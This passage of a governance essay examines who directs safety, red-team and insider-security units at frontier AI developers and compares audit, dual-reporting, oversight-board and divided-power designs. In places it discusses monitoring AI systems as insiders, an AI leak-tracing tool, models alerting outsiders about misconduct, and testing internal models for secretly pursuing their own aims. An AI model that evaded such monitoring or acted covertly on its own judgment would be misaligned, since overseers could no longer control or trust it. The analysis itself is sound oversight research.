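OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also gives more senior people a role. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The paper does not specify which decisions must go to the directors.

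By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to analyse them for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". Its public roadmap doesn't name a unit or executive to run this. All full-time employees, who would be among those monitored, receive the unredacted version, as do the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

A combined programme makes sense because a person could use a model to steal secrets, and the evidence might be spread across the records of both. But a model's logs often also show what employees asked it to do. Continuous monitoring that seems reasonable for a model can therefore become continuous monitoring of the researchers who use it, even if no one decided to watch them that closely. A company could limit this by requiring separate approval before an investigator uses a model's logs to open a case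 against a person.

The monitoring system would itself be an insider under the memo's definition. A version of ChatGPT that can read everyone's Slack messages and email has broader access than almost any employee. Another group would have to investigate it, because the insider-risk team chose the tool and depends on its results.

The two sets of proposals conflict over what a model should do if it discovers misconduct. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing by a model as a behavior that could amount to a leak. Forethought wants models to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. A company could accept both positions by deciding in advance whom a model may alert, and about what. If a chief executive then asked the leak-tracing tool to find the board's informants, the tool could report this to a designated independent director as part of its job, but telling a journalist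 would be a leak.

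## Who commands these units at frontier developers in 2026

A monitoring system can warn an independent director about an executive's improper search only if the company has such a director and has set up the system to contact them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published fairly detailed rules about who decides whether a model is safe to release, but much less about who commands the staff who investigate colleagues. Google DeepMind and xAI are vague about both.

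### OpenAI's safety department

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety department closer to the people who build its models. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first on an interim basis. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report, the department now answers to Mia Glaese, whose job OpenAI expanded to vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in decisions about models, products and launches.

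Chen may well be right, since testers who have worked with a model from the start can examine it better than those who first see it in the last week. But Glaese is now responsible for both research and the people who might interrupt it.

OpenAI did stop some research that summer, after the Hugging Face break-in. Glaese said staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter standards caused significant costs and delays. So OpenAI can interrupt its research at real expense when its top executives agree to do so. We don't know whether Glaese could have ordered the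 pause against their wishes.

Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI still has its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that its research leads for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

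The two accounts largely agree about who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin was concerned that no single team now has a complete view. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain has one, and anyone who wanted to soften a finding on any of these subjects would need to persuade only Jain.

### Who can stop an OpenAI release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025, sets out the company's formal rules for release decisions. Staff first write a report on what a model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel that OpenAI's leadership appoints, reads it and judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability. If so, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group can then recommend a launch or ask for more tests or stronger safeguards.

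The group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee. That person makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk and provides the resources for the work. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A member who wants a second year must therefore be reappointed by the executive whose launches the group reviews.

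The group can still make a reckless launch more awkward. OpenAI has promised to document its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, without highly sensitive details. If a chief executive rejects the group's advice, directors should therefore be able to find a record of it later, but there may be no record if the chief executive never consults the group.

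OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, which rated Astra critical for hacking, still relied on the old thresholds. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, chief executive Sam Altman classed the decision as "normal course", according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

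In its November 2026 post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the model runs in isolated environments. It must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before customers can. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring in the first stage, when it is least sure how the model will behave. In later stages, it relies more on the model behaving well.

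The review before internal use is important for insider risk. Once a model passes it, employees can give the model access to Slack, company code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post. The model then has an insider's access, possibly before anyone outside the company has heard of it. By contrast, the 2025 framework covered internal use mainly for agents that were a substantial advance on existing ones.

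Directors are involved through the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the framework, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports and review decisions. The board may then reverse those decisions.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 strengthened the committee. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public mission alongside profit, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee remains at the Foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own standards. The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a member of the board.

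On paper, people outside management can stop a launch that the chief executive wants, though they first need a reason to suspect that something is wrong. The framework lets the committee ask for reports but doesn't list any that it must receive before each launch. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority, but much of the real authority may belong to whoever briefs it.

The board of OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary, has a smaller role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, gives this board oversight of severe risks for European purposes. Important changes to the framework go to the board and to the Foundation's committee. A parent company normally appoints its subsidiary's directors, so this board is probably more useful to European regulators as a point of contact than as a check on Altman.

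### Years of warnings about OpenAI's security

The May document covers internal security only briefly. The chief information security officer is one of several officers who may propose changes to the document, but OpenAI doesn't specify whom that officer reports to. The document's entry on insider threats is a few lines about screening and training staff, watching for unusual activity, and isolating models while they run.

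Some OpenAI employees raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. Five people familiar with the matter said employees took these concerns to top executives and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

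One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was so large and tangled that it may have discouraged some would-be thieves, but an AI agent can now search it easily. Employees also worried about research documents on Slack and GitHub.

OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository doesn't contain model weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive work. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions "show that programme doing its job".

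Those actions followed a serious breach. In October OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and prosecutors charged one of its engineers, who has pleaded not guilty. According to a court filing, the engineer had also used an AI tool meant for employees to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. OpenAI's discovery of the device supports Widmann's point, but the engineer apparently got as much help from the AI tool as any other employee would have.

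Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, is now also in charge of securing the company's internal systems. One source said that in August Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to this work. The appointment makes practical sense, because a security chief with no engineers to spare could hardly have done that. But if security work and a product launch need the same engineers, Sottiaux will be responsible for both.

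Reuters relied on unnamed sources, some of whom may have left OpenAI on bad terms. OpenAI also replaced most of its directors in November 2023, so the first warnings went to a different board from the present one. Still, if the account is right, the employees could reach the board, as many reformers want, but for a long time this didn't get them the repairs they wanted.

### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

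Anthropic has given one official a larger formal role than OpenAI gives its advisory group. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 committed the company to keeping a responsible scaling officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the officer's duties, which include approving relevant decisions to train or release models and making sure that safety work has enough resources. The chief executive and this officer received reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, and shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

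Employees could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised that complaints about the officer could go to the directors. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions about risk or check other people's. In a bank, different people would normally do these two jobs. An officer who does both could end up reviewing complaints about a launch they approved.

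Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones, but other parts of Anthropic's approach have changed a lot. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fall short, arguing that a lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace. It now publishes partly redacted Risk Reports explaining whether it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks.

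The new policy gives directors and trustees a veto in one situation. If a rival has already released a model that can help design a pathogen, Anthropic might argue that releasing a similar model would add little danger because that help is already available. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a decision that rests partly on this kind of reasoning needs approval from both the board and the trust. This check is sensible because almost any launch can be defended by pointing to a competitor, but it works only if the executives admit that the comparison influenced them.

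Version 3.4 also deals with misuse of AI by a company's own leaders. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies have controls that stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on internal use. This comes close to what Forethought wants, but it is in a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. That excuse is reasonable for a costly pause but rather weaker here, since a company can restrict its chief executive's access without waiting for its rivals.

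### The trust, the founders and the board

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but that status doesn't make its directors answerable to the public, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. The company created the trust so that its five trustees could provide that accountability by choosing directors.

The trust controls a majority of the board seats, but its control over one of them is weak. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven directors. The trust elects three, and other shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding most of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The trust's three directors would need the seventh director's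 vote to dismiss a chief executive if the founders' three objected.

A majority of Anthropic's seven co-founders decides how to cast their joint 50.1% of the vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four founders can direct those votes. The founders can also overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees join them, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that investors who buy shares on the stock market will have no say in how the company is run. If a safety scandal broke, they could sell their shares but not replace anyone.

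This affects the Frontier Red Team directly because it reports to Jack Clark, one of the seven founders. Clark has enough standing to defend an unwelcome finding against other executives, probably more than any hired manager would have. But if he and the other founders agree to ignore the finding, the team cannot expect much help from shareholders.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its two current members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, and Novartis has to satisfy regulators before it can sell a drug. Because the committee has only two members, one of whom runs a large company, it will need help to do more than read what management sends.

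It is harder to tell who commands Anthropic's security department. It has a chief information security officer, but the documents on the trust and the scaling policy cover models and directors, not leak inquiries. It is unclear who would tell the safety committee if an executive misused such an inquiry.

### What twelve developers promised

Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. Most of the team work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk. They drew 65 criteria from practice in dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

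For each criterion, a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It scored 0% for not mentioning the subject and 50% for a decent but incomplete account. Statements worded "we will" scored higher than those worded "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for governance, another did it for everything else, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34% overall, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. These figures measure promises in published documents, so they don't count a company's private rules or show whether it follows its published ones. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

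Governance had both the highest best-practice score and the largest gap between that score and the median. A company that copied the strongest promise any competitor had made on each criterion would score 75%, but the median was only 20%. Developers don't need to invent much, since banks have long had risk officers and auditors.

| Developer | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Independent challenge to management | Internal audit |
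|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% |

Nine of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for a board committee. OpenAI shared the top score with Naver, a South Korean company. Naver promises that its board or risk committee will make the final decision, while OpenAI promises that its board may reverse a decision the chief executive has already made. Naver's board or committee would therefore have to look at the evidence every time, while OpenAI's board could go years without intervening.

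OpenAI's score of 50% for independent challenge also looks generous. It reflects the Safety Advisory Group, but the chief executive appoints the group's members and can bypass it. No company scored higher, and seven scored 10% or less. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, the in-house function that checks a company's controls and reports to the board.

Some of these scores are out of date. Anthropic scored 25% for board oversight partly because it had no designated risk committee, but it now has one. The researchers scored its May 2025 policy, so the credit they gave for its promise to pause training no longer applies. But outside reviews of its Risk Reports could earn a higher score than the old reviews, which covered only whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures.

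OpenAI's 90% score for its board committee is based only on the April 2025 framework, so it doesn't reflect the stronger powers to halt a release that the committee gained that October. OpenAI scored zero for having an executive risk officer. The May 2026 document mentions a chief compliance officer and a head of preparedness, which might now earn it some credit, depending on what happened to the Preparedness team. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and the researchers rescored them.

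### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. DeepMind is part of Google, which Alphabet owns, so a worrying test result could have to pass through many layers of management before a director saw it. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to publish evaluation results, only an aim to inform governments of some serious cases. Google may well have detailed internal rules, but outsiders can't identify who could stop a release.

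Microsoft is clearer about who is in charge. It gives designated senior executives authority over AI risks, has a chief responsible AI officer, and has the company's independent internal auditors review its framework. The researchers weren't sure whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed the procedure. An audit of the procedure alone would find little wrong with a red team that kept to its schedule but tested the wrong thing.

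Meta says a leadership team makes decisions about its models, and it promises to stop development if its safeguards fail. But the promise applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model. Meta consults outside experts where it thinks they are relevant.

xAI promises to protect whistleblowers and says that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks are serious and unjustifiable. It scored nothing for reporting risks to senior management and the board. It also released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, despite having promised to share evaluation results, which is a reminder of how little a good score can mean.

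### The five powers at each company

"Undisclosed" in the table means that none of the documents or news reports described above identifies who holds the power.

| Company and unit | Directs the work | Receives findings | Provides funding | Can appoint or dismiss the head | Controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, model safety | Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese | Safety Advisory Group, then chief executive; board committee can ask | Chief executive or a delegate | Undisclosed | Company publishes results and may redact them; who decides is undisclosed |
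| OpenAI, internal security | Chief information security officer; Thibault Sottiaux leads the repair of internal systems | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, though Sottiaux can reassign engineers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic, model safety | Jack Clark, for the Frontier Red Team | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer, then board and trust, under the 2025 policy | Responsible scaling officer oversees resources, under the 2025 policy | Undisclosed | Company publishes Risk Reports with redactions |
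| Anthropic, internal security | Chief information security officer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Google DeepMind | Undisclosed | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No commitment to publish test results |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives, for AI risks | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Company promises to publish evaluations and risk ratings |
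| Meta | Undisclosed | A leadership team | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Company promises documents on its models |
| xAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Company promises to share results but did not do so for Grok 4 |

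## Ways to separate these units from executive command

Outsiders can't tell who could dismiss the head of security at any of these companies, though in most firms it would be the chief executive. To make security and red-team units more independent of executives, a company could use internal audit, dual reporting, a separate oversight board, or a division of powers among several officials. Each design takes different powers away from executives, and a company could use more than one.

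Suppose a news site publishes details of a confidential board discussion about delaying a launch. The chief executive suspects a director who has often questioned the company's launches, and asks the security chief to search that director's messages. The suspicion may be correct, as it apparently was at HP, so a workable design must allow proper searches as well as stop improper ones.

### Internal audit

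Large companies often divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model. The first line is the people whose work creates a risk, such as researchers training a model. The second line sets limits on that work and monitors it. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board instead of management.

A security unit belongs in two of these lines. It is part of the second line when it watches researchers for signs of theft, but it is the first line for the risk that its own searches pose to employees' privacy. Someone else, perhaps a privacy officer, then has to set limits on the searches, and auditors have to check that the limits work. A company will probably overlook the need for this oversight if it thinks of its security unit only as a monitor.

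*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes the case for such a team at AI developers. A head of research whose career would benefit from a launch may play down its risks when reporting to the board. The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, gives directors a second opinion and tells them how far to trust a risk officer's estimate of a risk.

The audit team gets its powers from a written charter. Schuett suggests that the charter cover all of a company's risk management and let the auditors read documents, attend meetings and talk to staff. If an executive refuses them access, they report the refusal to the board. Senior managers hear the findings but can't interfere with the work. When the chief audit executive thinks management has accepted too much risk, the two sides discuss it first, and the board hears about it if they can't agree.

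Schuett would start with a chief audit executive and two auditors, and have two or more people spend perhaps two to four weeks on each subject. One suggested method is to ask an engineer to break a rule and see whether anyone notices. This method suits security units well. An auditor could have an investigator request a colleague's messages without an open case, to see whether the software blocks the request or anyone objects.

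Such a small team can't check every search. If the insider-risk team runs 400 searches a year and the auditors check 40 at random, the auditors have a 10% chance of picking any given improper search. They could also check every search that involves a director, a lawyer or an auditor. That would add little work, and it would catch the search in the example if the security unit had logged it.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out more of the practical choices. Auditors can examine a model, the technical systems around it, or the way people make decisions about it. For a leak inquiry, an audit of decisions would establish who may approve a search, and an audit of systems would establish whether the software blocks unapproved searches. Auditing decisions alone takes few resources but can be misleading. Before its 2017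 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it hadn't patched known flaws.

Auditors also need interviews, incident records and internal messages to learn what a company's staff do, because policies and organisation charts show only what the company intends. Giving auditors access to everything would increase the risk of theft, so Gomez and colleagues suggest tiers of access and monitored sessions with time limits. If auditors still can't see enough, they should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

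The paper favours a mixed team, in which an employee leads the audits and brings in outside specialists. The employee can keep the most sensitive records from the specialists, and the specialists' involvement makes it harder to dismiss the result as a company's assessment of itself. This arrangement would suit audits of insider-risk files, which contain private details about people who may be innocent. Auditors who came from the security department would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls they had helped to design.

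Professional standards require auditors to reassess a company's risks at least once a year. Major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits. Software could check search logs continuously, but someone would need to verify that it works correctly.

Internal audit mostly reviews actions after they happen. An auditor might tell the board in March that the security chief had no good reason to search a director's messages in January, but the chief executive would have read them by then. The board also has to act on the finding. OpenAI employees reportedly took security concerns to their board and waited a long time for fixes.

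Schuett admits there is little evidence for the benefits he expects. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but nobody had studied its effects at an AI developer. An audit team could also be incompetent or pursue its own agenda, so he wants outsiders to review it every two or three years.

In 2023 Schuett found no public sign of an internal audit team at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, had one. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many developers have signed, now encourages them to set one up. The code covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. As Gomez and colleagues explain, its eighth commitment requires a developer to assign and document responsibility for checking how it identifies, reduces and monitors these risks. The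 results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The commitment also calls for the people responsible to have adequate staff, money, information and computing power, and enough independence to assess risks without bias.

Under the code, developers can choose who does the checking and how to organise it, so a well-protected audit team would satisfy the code, but a weaker arrangement might too. Because the code is about risks from models, it probably wouldn't cover an improper search of a director's messages, even if the search stopped the director from asking about those risks.

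### Dual reporting, with protection for the head and the budget

Unlike internal audit, which adds a team to the company, dual reporting changes the position of an existing unit. It works best if the rules also protect the unit's head and budget from management. The US government has used versions of this for decades.

Inspectors general look for fraud, waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The president can remove them, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons. Congress tightened these rules in 2022 after earlier firings, according to Law & Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*.

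The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of new weapons under realistic combat conditions. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must explain any removal to both houses of Congress. The director can report findings directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and is independent of the officials who buy weapons. The armed services must promptly hand over their test results. The director may advise on the earlier tests that engineers use to improve a design but can't be responsible for them, so the office doesn't judge weapons it helped develop.

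The law also requires the president's budget to list the office's spending separately and the director to answer requests for information from Congress, according to OpenJurist's *10 USC 139*. The Secretary may comment on the director's reports to Congress. PolicyRisk, which summarises the same law, adds that the director must have enough professional staff.

A red team with similar rights at an AI developer could bypass the head of research to report a dangerous finding, and the chief executive would have to explain to the board why the team's leader should be removed. In 2025, the US government tested how much protection such rights provide.

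### What the law did and did not prevent in 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, President Donald Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes the notice as a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, and eight of the inspectors sued.

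That September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law by giving Congress neither the notice nor the reasons, but she didn't reinstate the inspectors. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025) explains that Trump could have removed them again 30 days later by following the procedure. The judge didn't consider losing those 30 days the kind of irreparable harm that justifies reinstatement.

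Reyes postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, whom the law protected more strongly than inspectors general. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress can't limit the removal of those commissioners to cases such as neglect or misconduct. The ruling didn't address inspectors general. Three weeks later, Reyes set a timetable for both sides in the inspectors general's case to request a final judgment without a trial.

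The law limited Trump's choice of temporary replacements to employees of an inspector general's office. Even so, Government Executive reports that he replaced the acting heads of three offices. One of those he replaced, René Rocque at the Education Department, had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts there. The Senate approved Cheryl Mason as the permanent inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where she had been a senior adviser to the secretary.

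The White House called the dismissed inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", in effect accusing them of following their own agenda. A protected watchdog can do that, which is a serious objection to dual reporting. But the 30-day rule exists partly to test such accusations, by requiring the president to set out the evidence in each case. Congress received almost no explanation for the 17 dismissals, so it could not assess the accusation.

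At the Pentagon's testing office, the cuts fell mainly on the staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop work that the law didn't require. He said this would save $300 million a year and that redundant functions were affecting the department's ability to deploy weapons quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). He also temporarily put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge of the office, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The Navy's weapons are among those the office has to judge.

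The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by the following January, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of weapons programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. With 45 posts, the office had just under four programmes per civilian post, compared with about three before the cuts. It would have had nearly six if it had kept the old list, so part of the loss is in the programmes it no longer oversees.

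The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had too many to follow, or had to cover unfamiliar kinds of weapons. They thought the armed forces were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The office also lost access to test data for about two months after work stopped on a support contract. GAO did find that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

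The law preserved the office and its duty to oversee the largest programmes. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* notes that the director can choose to add others, and has historically done so when Congress asked. At a hearing in July 2025, the nominee for director, Amy Henninger, declined to promise senators that this would continue. A week later, before Henninger took office, the office published its shorter list.

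The office's coverage is thinnest on a faster route for fielding new weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on this route, even though it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand its oversight of them. Some of its staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid legally required tests. If an AI developer's rules require red-team tests only for major releases, it could similarly avoid them by calling a powerful new model an update.

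### Stronger protection inside a company

A company could protect a unit's head from dismissal more strongly than Congress can protect an agency head. The Supreme Court based its decision on the president's constitutional power over the executive branch, which a chief executive does not have. A company's rules could require the consent of its independent directors before anyone dismisses the head of security or the red team. This requirement would slow a chief executive down and create a record, even if the directors usually agreed.

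A promise of "enough" staff is hard to enforce because reasonable people can disagree about what is enough. A minimum number of staff, or a fixed share of the company's computing power for testing, would make a cut obvious. If the unit's head is dismissed, the company should also automatically send their unfinished findings to the independent directors, since people who lose their jobs usually lose access to their files the same day.

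These rules work only if the people who can change them uphold them, and at Anthropic those people may include the founders. A weak board might also approve a dismissal without hearing from the unit, and a protected budget helps little if the directors won't defend it.

Two superiors can also cause confusion. Each may assume that the other is watching the unit, or a clever security chief may play them off against each other. The company can reduce this danger by assigning each power to only one of them. For example, management alone would command the response to a cyberattack, including which servers to disconnect, and the independent directors would receive a report within a few days.

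The rules should state what the head can be dismissed for, such as searching messages without an approved case, so that they don't protect a unit that pursues its own aims. A fixed term would also make it harder for the head to build up power as J. Edgar Hoover did.

### A separate overseeing board

Apollo Research has proposed that the people who test a model should not decide whether the company may use it. In Apollo's report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined internal deployment, a company's use of its own models. They expected the most capable systems to be available inside companies first, and thought some might never reach customers.

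Before employees use such a model, a team of technical and governance staff would test it for dangerous abilities and for signs that it secretly pursues its own aims. The team would also restrict what the model can do, then report to a separate board. The board would make the final decision, consulting outside experts if unsure. If it approved, it would write a policy on who may use the model and for what purposes.

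Stix and colleagues suggest that the board could continue its oversight after that by reviewing usage every day, auditing people's permissions and having software lock out anyone who breaks the policy. It could also share information with selected employees and government agencies. Its members would be outside experts chosen by the company or, once models became a national security concern, government officials.

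The proposal covers models rather than security staff, but OpenAI's reported leak-tracing tool is an internally deployed model. Such a board could require its approval for any search aimed at a director, and the tool could block unapproved searches. A security chief could still search a director's messages with ordinary email software, so the board's rules would have to cover these searches whatever tool is used.

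It is unclear how outside experts with other jobs would review usage every day. They would rely on staff to prepare the figures, and if those staff worked for the chief executive, the board would see only what the staff chose to include. The board would therefore need a few employees of its own. Internal audit would still be useful, because the board would be checking compliance with a policy it had written.

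A company that creates such a board can usually abolish it. Schuett notes that Google closed an outside advisory council on AI a week after announcing it. Stix and colleagues cite OpenAI's former board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the members who had dismissed him lost their seats. A chief executive could not remove a board of government officials, but the president might be able to, as presidents have removed inspectors general.

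Voting rules offer another kind of protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists options for Congress that include requiring a minimum number of members, or a large majority, before an agency can act. The drawback is that the agency may act slowly or not at all. If a company's overseeing board had five seats and needed four votes, two vacancies would leave it unable to act. The rules would have to specify what happens until the seats are filled. A search of someone's messages should probably wait, but an order to stop a dangerous model should stay in force.

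Security staff need to act quickly during an attack, such as the theft of a model's weights, so they could have standing permission to lock accounts, disconnect machines and preserve records without waiting for a board of experts. They would need approval only before reading what people wrote, which is rarely necessary to stop an attack. A company could allow exceptions for emergencies, provided that someone outside the unit reviewed each one within a day or two.

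### Dividing the powers of an investigation

A company can also divide an investigation into four jobs and give each to a different person. A legal officer outside the security unit decides whether there is enough reason to open an inquiry and sets its limits in writing. A technician then collects records within those limits. A third person, who took no part in either step, judges the evidence, and a fourth decides on any punishment.

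Software can enforce part of this. Stix and colleagues suggest that AI companies borrow from the controls on nuclear weapons, which require two people to act together, and from computer systems that need authorisation from several people. A search tool could likewise be set to run only after both the legal officer and the technician have entered their approval.

As a rough illustration, suppose each of the four would go along with an improper request half the time, and that they decide independently. The search needs two people to go along with it, so it happens 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). An improper punishment needs all four, so it happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But if all four depend on the chief executive for their jobs, they may well give in together, and the chance could be close to 50%.

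Dividing the powers also blocks some legitimate work. If each person mistakenly rejects 5% of proper requests, about 10% of proper searches never take place (1 − 0.95²), and about 19% of justified cases never lead to punishment (1 − 0.95⁴). That may be acceptable when the subject is a director, but the company might prefer fewer steps for an employee who has just copied a training program onto a private laptop.

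Several people were involved in the CIA's searches in 2014, but some of them relied on what the others had told them. Whoever judges the evidence should therefore see the original records, not just the investigators' account of them.

With four people involved, each can blame the others when something goes wrong. It helps if each of them signs for one decision. For example, the legal officer answers for the reason and the technician for staying within the limits. This is probably the best of the four designs at preventing self-direction, because no one person can both open a case and search for evidence. An investigator who has become obsessed with a suspect would have trouble continuing alone.

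### The director's messages

The table shows how the chief executive's request might proceed under each design. "Independent directors" means directors who aren't executives, other than the one under suspicion.

| Design | Who must approve | Who is told | Where the request can be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive command alone | Chief executive | Nobody else | Only if the security chief refuses and risks dismissal |
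| Internal audit | Chief executive | Chief audit executive, who tells the independent directors | Usually only after the search, unless the company must notify the auditors beforehand |
| Dual reporting | Chief executive, as part of daily work | Independent directors, who receive the findings | The security chief can refuse, and the directors can block a dismissal |
| Separate overseeing board | Overseeing board, for any search aimed at a director | Overseeing board, through automatic alerts | The software refuses to run the search, or the board rejects it |
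| Division of powers | Legal officer, on written grounds | Technician, then the person who judges the evidence | Before the search by the legal officer or technician; afterwards by whoever judges the evidence or decides on punishment |

Dual reporting makes it easier for the security chief to refuse when the chief executive orders a search aimed at the board, but it doesn't require them to refuse. A security chief who shares the chief executive's suspicion could run the search the same day. To close this gap, the company could require an independent director to approve such searches, in addition to protecting the security chief's job.

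The chair should not automatically approve investigations, because at HP the chair had ordered the inquiry. The company needs to name an independent director in advance to do this instead, and a substitute in case that director is the suspect.

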